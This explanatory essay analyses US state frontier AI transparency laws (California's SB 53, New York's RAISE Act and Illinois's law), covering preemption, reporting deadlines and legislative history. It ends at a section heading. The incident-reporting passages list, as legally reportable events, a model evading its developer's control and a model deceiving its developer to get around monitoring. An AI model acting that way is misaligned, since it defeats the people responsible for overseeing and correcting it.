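# Floors and ceilings in frontier AI law: whether a transparency statute should be a minimum that other jurisdictions can exceed

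## What makes a law a floor or a ceiling

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Three American states have one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and require developers to report serious incidents to the state.

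The statutes are nearly identical, and much of the dispute about them concerns what other governments may add. A floor is a legal minimum that lets other governments require more, while a ceiling bars them from doing so. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, gives the federal Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. The Act overrides weaker state pollution standards but leaves stricter ones in place. If Congress had made the same standard a ceiling, states could not have set tighter limits.

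A law can be strict or lenient whether it is a floor or a ceiling. A federal ceiling that included yearly audits would demand more of a developer than a federal floor that required only a web page, so someone who wants strong rules may reasonably prefer a high ceiling to a low floor. The choice also affects which governments keep making rules. For that reason, the law professor William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that the power to set a floor and the power to set a ceiling are less alike than they seem.

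### How one law displaces another

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. In the United States, it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express and implied forms.

Express preemption depends on words in the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, forbids states from making laws about airlines' prices, routes or services.

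Implied preemption depends on what courts infer from a statute's structure and purpose. Under field preemption, Congress has taken over a whole subject and left no room for state rules, even helpful ones. Nuclear safety is such a field, so a state cannot write its own radiation standards for a power plant. Under conflict preemption, a state law is invalid because it conflicts with a particular federal law. Sometimes nobody can obey both, as when federal law fixes the wording of a drug label and state law demands different wording. Sometimes a company could obey both, but the state law would defeat the federal purpose, which Duke University (2022) calls obstacle preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit that would have required airbags, because federal regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraints. A federal standard can therefore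 be a ceiling even if Congress never wrote that states may not exceed it.

Legislators use a savings clause to protect named state laws, or stricter ones, from preemption. A federal AI statute might include a clause that leaves SB 53 in force. The Duke guide warns that how much such a clause protects depends heavily on its exact wording.

Harmonisation means making the laws of several jurisdictions alike, which doesn't require preemption. New York's legislators harmonised their law with California's when they repealed their first version of the RAISE Act and enacted one that copied California's definitions. Congress could harmonise state laws by passing one national law. It could also block state laws without setting a standard to replace them. *Null Preemption* (2010) calls this arrangement "null preemption" and distinguishes it from floors and ceilings, which both presuppose a federal rule.

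### Cities, states and Congress

People who argue about "preempting" AI laws may have any of three relations between governments in mind, and the law differs in each.

The California and Illinois laws are already ceilings, but only for local governments within each state. California's SB 53 cancels any local rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois's law declares the regulation of frontier models an "exclusive power and function of the State," which withdraws the subject from home rule, the constitutional power of Illinois cities to govern themselves. New York's law has no such clause, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

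No state can legally cap another state's law, because the Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law but does not rank the states against each other. A court can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but it does so under the federal Constitution, not because of another state's statute. SB 53's preemption clause accordingly covers only cities, counties and local agencies. All three statutes also make their duties "cumulative" with duties under other law, so a developer that has complied with California's statute must still comply fully with New York's and Illinois's.

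SB 53 becomes a ceiling for another state only if that state's legislators choose to copy it and add nothing, and any later session can undo that choice. Illinois's legislators copied the definitions and thresholds but added a yearly independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether the developer meets its legal duties. Neither of the other two states requires one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws together as a "de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) takes much the same view. This is a fair prediction of what large developers will do, since they offer their models in all three states. But the standard has no legal force in the other 47 states, where legislators may ignore it or go well beyond it.

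Only Congress can set a ceiling over every state. Federal agencies can also preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) traces this limit through the Supreme Court's cases. Under one of its clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The states also let developers avoid part of the overlap. Under a federal equivalence clause, a developer can choose to comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state's rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal version and then breaches it, the state treats that as a breach of state law. Under this clause, unlike under preemption, California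 chooses the federal standard, and the office must withdraw the designation if the standard stops meeting the test.

### Which developers the state laws cover

All three statutes start from the same definitions. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations to train it. The total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by training an existing model further.

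*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above the computing threshold in May 2026. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These are outsiders' estimates, but a developer's legal duty depends on how much computing it actually used.

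A developer of frontier models counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but only large ones must publish a frontier AI framework. In all three states, the civil penalties for a missed incident report apply only to large developers, even though smaller ones must also report.

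Catastrophic risk, in these laws, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
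- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not treat a fall in a company's share price as property damage. These limits leave out most of what people complain about in AI, including biased decisions and false answers. A state that regulates those subjects is regulating something different from SB 53 rather than exceeding it in any useful sense.

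These numbers are equal for now because they were copied, but nothing requires them to stay equal. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of frontier model and of both classes of developer. If California changed its threshold and New York did not, the two laws would differ even though neither legislature had set out to be stricter.

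### One incident, three deadlines

The rules on incident reports show how differences between state laws burden developers. Developers must report any critical safety incident involving a frontier model. The state laws' shared definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

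Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers find logs that give them good reason to believe a model has done the last of these.

| State | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer | The report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | an office in the Department of Financial Services |
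| Illinois | 72 hours | learns facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |

Once all three laws are in force, a developer can meet every reporting deadline by meeting the strictest one, because a report filed in all three states within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the same deadline applies in all three states, and the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

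When a reporting deadline starts to run matters as well as its length. If the engineers need until Friday to confirm what they saw, the company might argue that it "discovered" the incident only then, which would put California's deadline more than two weeks away. Illinois's 72 hours would have run out on Thursday, before the engineers were sure. A report filed by Illinois's deadline would still satisfy California's law, which sets no earliest date for reporting, and all three statutes let the developer amend a report later.

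Keeping track of the rules takes some work, even for specialists. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours. Crowell & Moring advises companies to plan around Illinois's 24-hour rule as the most demanding, although California and New York have the same rule.

Other duties differ in definition or format, so meeting one does not satisfy the next, and each difference adds cost. New York requires large developers to file an ownership statement every two years, Illinois requires a similar one every year, and California requires none. Differences in definition cause more trouble than differences in paperwork. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its accompanying code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the kind of harm, so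 a company operating on both continents has to classify the same event twice.

A small change can turn requirements that nest into requirements that differ. Only Illinois requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. California and New York prescribe no format, so one well-made file can serve all three. If New York's regulators issued their own template, a developer would have to prepare the same facts twice. They may well have that power. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's regulators can write rules directly, whereas California depends on its legislature for changes to the definitions.

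Contradictory duties are the hard case because a developer cannot meet them all, however much money or effort it spends. If one state ordered developers to publish the results of a bioweapons test and another forbade it, a company with a single public website would have to break one of the laws. The three frontier laws contain no such contradiction, and their drafters included provisions for resolving one if it arises. SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document where necessary "to comply with any federal or state law", and the New York and Illinois texts have matching provisions.

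A developer can satisfy most overlapping transparency duties by meeting the strictest one, because a disclosure law usually sets the least a company must reveal and the latest day it may do so. None of these statutes punishes a developer for revealing more or sooner. In Gluck's comparison, California and New York define catastrophic risk identically and, with one small exception, require the same contents in the report that must accompany a new model. California asks developers to describe how they "approach" each part of risk management and New York asks how they "handle" it, but Gluck thinks this difference may have no practical effect.

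Nested duties can still be expensive. An Illinois audit breaks no rule in California, but the developer has to pay for it. A company that runs one compliance programme, as Crowell & Moring recommend, will apply the 72-hour deadline everywhere, including in California, where legislators chose 15 days. Developers can comply with all of these duties at once, so the objection to a floor has to be that the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, and that a fourth state may be stricter still.

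## California's SB 53, the first frontier transparency law

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have controlled how companies trained and released frontier models, whereas SB 53 mostly makes them publish what they do. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September hearing, SB 1047 covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused deaths or property damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat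 offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic uses. But he wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing, so long as it was based on evidence.

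To gather that evidence, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It argued that developers know the most about the risks of their own models, and cited tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about lung cancer, as an example of what can happen when such knowledge stays private. The group recommended public disclosure, mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary incident reports from users, and protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law. It also wanted outsiders to check companies' claims. It warned against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, since small firms can build powerful models,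 as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done.

### How the bill narrowed in 2025

Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations, and at first legislators made the bill stricter. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for a yearly independent audit of whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. Few firms could do these audits, so the committee set the requirement to begin in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow.

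The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. By 5 September, legislators had dropped it and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Committee staff describe these and the other changes as attempts to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Earlier versions in 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
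| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
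| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| People killed or seriously hurt in a "catastrophic" event | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The lower casualty figure is the only change in the table that widened the law. Legislators also deleted a requirement in the July text that a developer publish its reasons if it released a model despite a catastrophic risk.

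These concessions did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce or two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In a joint letter, they called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that the revenue threshold let smaller developers of dangerous models escape the main duties, and quoted the working group in support. They had a point about the threshold, because basing the main duties on company revenue went against the group's advice. Legislators had also departed from that advice by leaving out independent checks.

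Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill. The Senate's final vote on 13 September was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's legislative database entry *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### What developers have to do

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only inside the company. The statute prescribes the subjects but lets the developer decide how to address each one. The developer must then follow its framework and review it every year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

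When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only list the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a model card, a technical document companies commonly publish with a new model.

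Transparency reports cover only released models, although some of the most serious risks may appear before release. Large developers must therefore also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of models in internal use. These summaries are confidential and due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. In published documents, developers may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

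The incident-reporting system also informs the state more than the public. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the office, which must review developers' reports and may review the public's. These reports are all exempt from California's public-records law. The public gets a yearly summary without company names, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027. The office or the attorney general can pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

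SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

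An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and only from large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or break their own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up. SB 1047's formula would have allowed a $10 million penalty for a first offence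 involving a model that took $100 million of computing to train.

### A ceiling for cities and a blueprint for states

Legislators added the cap on local rules as they narrowed the bill. It's a small ceiling that stops a city from imposing its own safety audits on frontier developers but still lets it limit how its police use AI. The cap also covers rules adopted up to nine months before the signing, so it cancels any ordinance on catastrophic risk that a city might have passed while the bill was pending.

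SB 53 contains no instruction to other states. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for them while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework. New York's legislators later used it that way.

SB 53 defers more to the federal government. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. The statute also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Defense Department contract forbade a developer to disclose anything about a particular model, the developer could leave that model out of its published documents, even if Congress had passed no law on the subject. The developer would still owe California every duty that the contract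 did not contradict.

### How a federal rule can stand in for a state one

No comprehensive federal rule exists yet, so SB 53's federal equivalence clause is easiest to explain with a hypothetical one. Under this rule, a federal agency would give developers seven days to report the same incidents that California lists, and would keep California's 24-hour rule for emergencies.

California's Office of Emergency Services would first have to designate the rule by adopting a regulation. Seven days is stricter than 15, so the rule should pass the state's equivalence test, provided that it also aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Even then, the office would not have to designate it.

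Designation affects a developer only if it declares to the office that it intends to use the federal rule. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office withdraws the designation.

If the company then reports an incident on the ninth day, it has broken both the federal rule and SB 53, even though nine days would have met California's own deadline. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the company is a large developer. The same would hold if the office had designated a federal guidance document, which might not bind anyone under federal law. A company that chose to follow the guidance would make it enforceable against itself in California.

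The clause replaces only the incident-reporting duties, so the company would still owe California its framework, transparency reports and summaries on internal use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the EU AI Act as an example of a standard that California would accept, but the clause covers only federal laws, regulations and guidance.

New York and Illinois adopted the same sequence of designation, declaration and compliance. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, compares the three states' clauses and finds Illinois's the broadest.

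| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges equivalence | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, consulting the attorney general |
| Is designation compulsory? | No | No | Yes, for a rule that qualifies |
| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits |
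| What compliance can replace | Incident-reporting duties | Incident-reporting duties | Duties under the whole Act |
| Must the developer copy its federal reports to the state? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |

A federal rule can qualify under SB 53 even if it doesn't require any report to the state, so a developer that relies on it might never tell California's Office of Emergency Services about an incident. New York closes this gap by requiring developers to copy its state office on reports they send to federal authorities.

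Illinois's clause lets a federal rule replace more state duties than California's or New York's does, but its test is harder to meet. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, also calls the clause broader than the other two. However, a federal rule must pass every part of Illinois's test before it can replace any of the state's duties. A federal law with excellent incident reporting but no audits could qualify in California and New York, but Illinois would still require developers to file incident reports.

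It is also uncertain how much of Illinois's law a qualifying federal rule would replace. Under the Illinois law, a developer counts as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Morrison Foerster reads this as covering the framework, audit and incident-reporting duties. It could also cover the yearly ownership statement, which the test for a qualifying federal rule does not mention.

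### When the federal rule is weaker

A federal rule that is weaker than a state's law and not substantially equivalent to it cannot qualify under that state's clause, so the developer has to comply with both. The hypothetical seven-day rule would probably fail to qualify in New York and Illinois, where the usual deadline is 72 hours. None of the statutes defines "substantially equivalent", so state officials would decide, and officials in different states could disagree about the same rule.

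In that case, California's clause would do little to reduce the developer's work, because the developer could send California the report it already had to give the other two states. The clauses would help much more if a federal law matched the strictest state's law on every point, including audits.

Federal rules can also weaken after a state has accepted them. If the federal agency later extended its deadline to 30 days, California's office would have to revoke the designation, and the state's 15-day deadline would apply again. New York's office has the same duty. Illinois's agency must issue updated guidance on its website, a vaguer instruction that presumably has the same effect.

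State officials therefore decide whether a federal rule can replace their own, which is why the clauses preserve a floor. By contrast, a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have accepted a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or certain agreements with a federal agency. It would also have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Its summary mentions no test of whether those requirements were as strict, so a weak federal law could have ended a stronger state one without preempting it.

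Morrison Foerster suggests that the enacted clauses may protect the state laws in court. If Congress passed an AI law that did not mention preemption, developers could argue that state duties obstructed it. A state could reply that it already lets developers comply by following federal rules. This reply would work best where the federal and state standards were close. It would be weak against the reasoning in the *Geier* airbag case, in which federal regulators had deliberately left companies a choice. If Congress deliberately chose a lenient rule, state officials would refuse to designate it as equivalent, and the obstacle would remain. The clauses also could not save a state law from express preemption.

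### Whether SB 53 could serve as a national standard

Congress could also copy SB 53 into federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued against this in November 2025. It called SB 53 a good first step for transparency but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, because the law lacks verification, minimum standards, emergency powers and a way to keep up with technology. ARI also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

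The complaint about verification is correct. SB 53 makes a company's promises binding but doesn't require anyone to check them, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general suspecting a violation. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, so SB 53 doesn't protect an outside tester who finds something alarming. ARI could cite Newsom's own working group, which had concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent checks. The best excuse for leaving out audits is that few qualified auditors existed, and even the committee that wanted audits was prepared to wait until 2030. Illinois's legislators required yearly audits from 2028.

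ARI slightly overstates its case on minimum standards when it argues that a company could lawfully publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. The statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" such risks, so a bare refusal might not count, though a very thin protocol probably would. If a company discovers a serious danger in a model already on the market, SB 53 does not require it to reduce the danger unless its own framework promises to do so. The penalties may discourage ambitious promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a commitment but not for declining to make one.

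The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, defends the law's limited scope. It argues that researchers have not yet agreed on standards for dangerous AI behaviour, so legislators who wrote technical requirements now would be regulating hypothetical harms. Disclosure, in its view, leaves companies free to experiment and gives the state information it can use to write better rules later. The limited scope also had a political advantage, since Newsom signed this bill after vetoing the broader one.

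Anthropic made a different argument in its letter of support, which committee staff reproduced. Several leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but competition might tempt them to cut back as models grew more powerful. A common legal duty would reduce that temptation without removing it, because SB 53 requires a company to keep publishing a framework but lets it weaken its commitments. A company that did so would have to publish the change and explain it, which may deter some companies more than others.

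Both sides worry about the computing threshold. The Reason Foundation estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms usually doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train four years earlier with about an eighth of the computing, well below the threshold. Newsom raised much the same problem when he vetoed SB 1047. The threshold would still cover the largest new models, because their developers keep using more computing, but it would miss smaller models with capabilities that once worried legislators.

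California can fix this fairly easily because its legislature passes many bills every year and will receive annual advice on the definitions. ARI argues that Congress often takes years to amend a law even when its members broadly agree on the change, so a federal version would need to let an agency adjust the threshold, the contents of frameworks and the list of reportable incidents. This objection is strongest against a federal ceiling, because every state would have to wait for Congress to replace an outdated threshold. Under a federal floor, an outdated threshold would still be a nuisance, but any state could adopt a better one.

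SB 53 gives an authority that receives one of its 24-hour warnings no new power to make the developer withdraw or restrict the model. This gap would be a problem whether the law were a floor or a ceiling. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a court order. ARI wants federal experts to have legal powers to respond, which makes sense for models used in every state, but a power to stop a company's product would also be the hardest part of such a law to pass.

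The Reason Foundation worries that SB 53's reports could become a box-ticking exercise that buries the useful facts, because large developers must file regular summaries of their internal risk assessments even when little has changed. If that happens, it expects legislators to turn to heavier regulatory tools. Its defence of a narrow law therefore depends on someone being able to change the law once the reports reveal its flaws. If Congress enacted SB 53's text as a ceiling, California would still have the information but could no longer pass a stricter law in response.

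## New York's RAISE Act, rewritten to match California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The New York bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted it to be stronger than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators accepted a rewrite based on SB 53. The bill's history is the most direct evidence so far on whether aligning state laws weakens the stricter ones.

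### The bill that passed in June 2025

The bill applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Before deploying a frontier model, they had to publish a safety and security protocol and adopt safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". They also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Gluck, who compared this version with SB 53, puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with limited human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

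The strictest provision barred large developers from deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to customers, with exceptions for training, development and testing. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* reproduces the section.

Suppose a developer's tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that users could easily bypass its safeguards. The June bill would probably have made releasing the model illegal. Under SB 53, the developer could release it with a summary of the test results unless the developer's own framework prohibited that, and the developer could change the framework first.

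The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* objected that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. This was a problem for developers, who would have had to guess before each release which risks the attorney general would consider unreasonable. But courts apply standards of reasonableness in many areas of law, and a judge would have made the final decision.

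The June bill also required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A developer would probably have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if the thieves had not yet used them. SB 53 does not require this.

In other respects SB 53 was stricter. The June bill did not require transparency reports on new models or summaries of the risks from internal use, and it placed no duties on developers below the spending threshold. Its casualty threshold was about twice California's, and its definition of critical harm did not mention models that evade human control. Adopting California's text would therefore add some duties and remove others.

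### How a New York governor changes a bill after it passes

In New York, the governor and legislative leaders often renegotiate a controversial bill after both chambers have passed it. By custom, legislators hold the bill until the governor asks for it, which may not happen until late December. The governor then usually has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and can demand changes, called chapter amendments, in return for signing. If legislative leaders agree, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature passes a second one to amend it. According to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, nothing obliges legislators to pass the second bill, but no legislature has ever broken such a deal. Hochul has sought changes to about one bill in seven, more than any earlier governor.

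This procedure gives a governor more control over wording than a veto does. Newsom could only accept or reject SB 1047 as passed. Hochul could draft the law she wanted and offer legislators a choice between that version and no law.

The six-month wait also gave opponents time to lobby. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts in the state worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 more on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Some opponents wanted no law at all. The trade group NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act and Support New York AI Innovators* asked for a veto partly because the bill would add to a "growing patchwork" of state rules.

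### The December redline

On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent legislators a marked-up copy of the bill that crossed out all of its text and replaced it with SB 53's, almost word for word. Issie Lapowsky broke the story for Transformer, citing two people who had reviewed the document, under a headline that called the result an "SB 53 copycat". City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), whose reporters saw the proposed changes, describe them in much the same way, so there is little doubt about what Hochul proposed.

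The redline removed the bar on release and replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reported that it also extended the usual reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million for any violation.

Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, had publicly asked for a law closer to California's. Its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State that with similar frameworks in both states, "we've just created a national standard". In private, the group may have wanted less change than Hochul did. Lapowsky's sources said the group had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's.

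Legislators took the redline as Hochul's final offer, and City & State reported that if it was, a veto looked likely. But Hochul gave ground over the following days. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, secured a new state office to oversee developers, and got the word "detail" added to the requirement that developers describe their safety plans. They did not recover the bar on release or the spending threshold.

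Hochul signed the June text of the bill into law on 19 December, although she objected in her approval memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, and the Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text had an effective date of 19 March, so the stricter law was apparently in force for eight days before the amendment replaced it and moved the effective date to January 2027.

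### The three versions compared

| | RAISE bill, June 2025 | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release standard | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | None |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Reportable if there is evidence of increased risk | Not reportable | Not reportable |
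| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight office | Attorney general and state homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
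| Ownership statement | None | None | Every two years |
| General power to make rules | None | None | Yes |
| Transparency reports and summaries on internal use | None | Required | Required |
| Special whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None |

The rewritten act keeps the 72-hour deadline but applies it to fewer incidents. Lapowsky wrote that Hochul's proposed text required reports only after harm had occurred. That is nearly right, but developers must also report when a model dangerously deceives them, even if nobody has been hurt.

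The ownership rules are new to New York. Under the amending law, as the New York State Senate published it, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current statement and paying a share of the new office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the law sets no safety test for filing, so a developer with weak safeguards can still meet it.

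Lawyers and analysts disagree about when the audit requirement was removed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protection among the provisions that the March amendment removed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) places both removals before the bill's passage. The legislative texts support MultiState. The New York State Senate's copy of the bill as introduced requires a yearly audit, but the section that legislators passed in June does not.

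The final law does not require audits either. Like SB 53, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the codified section, requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. Legislators, not Hochul, removed the audit requirement, and they did so before SB 53 became law. Bores's office said the whistleblower section was dropped because New York's general labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

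### Whether the floor became a ceiling

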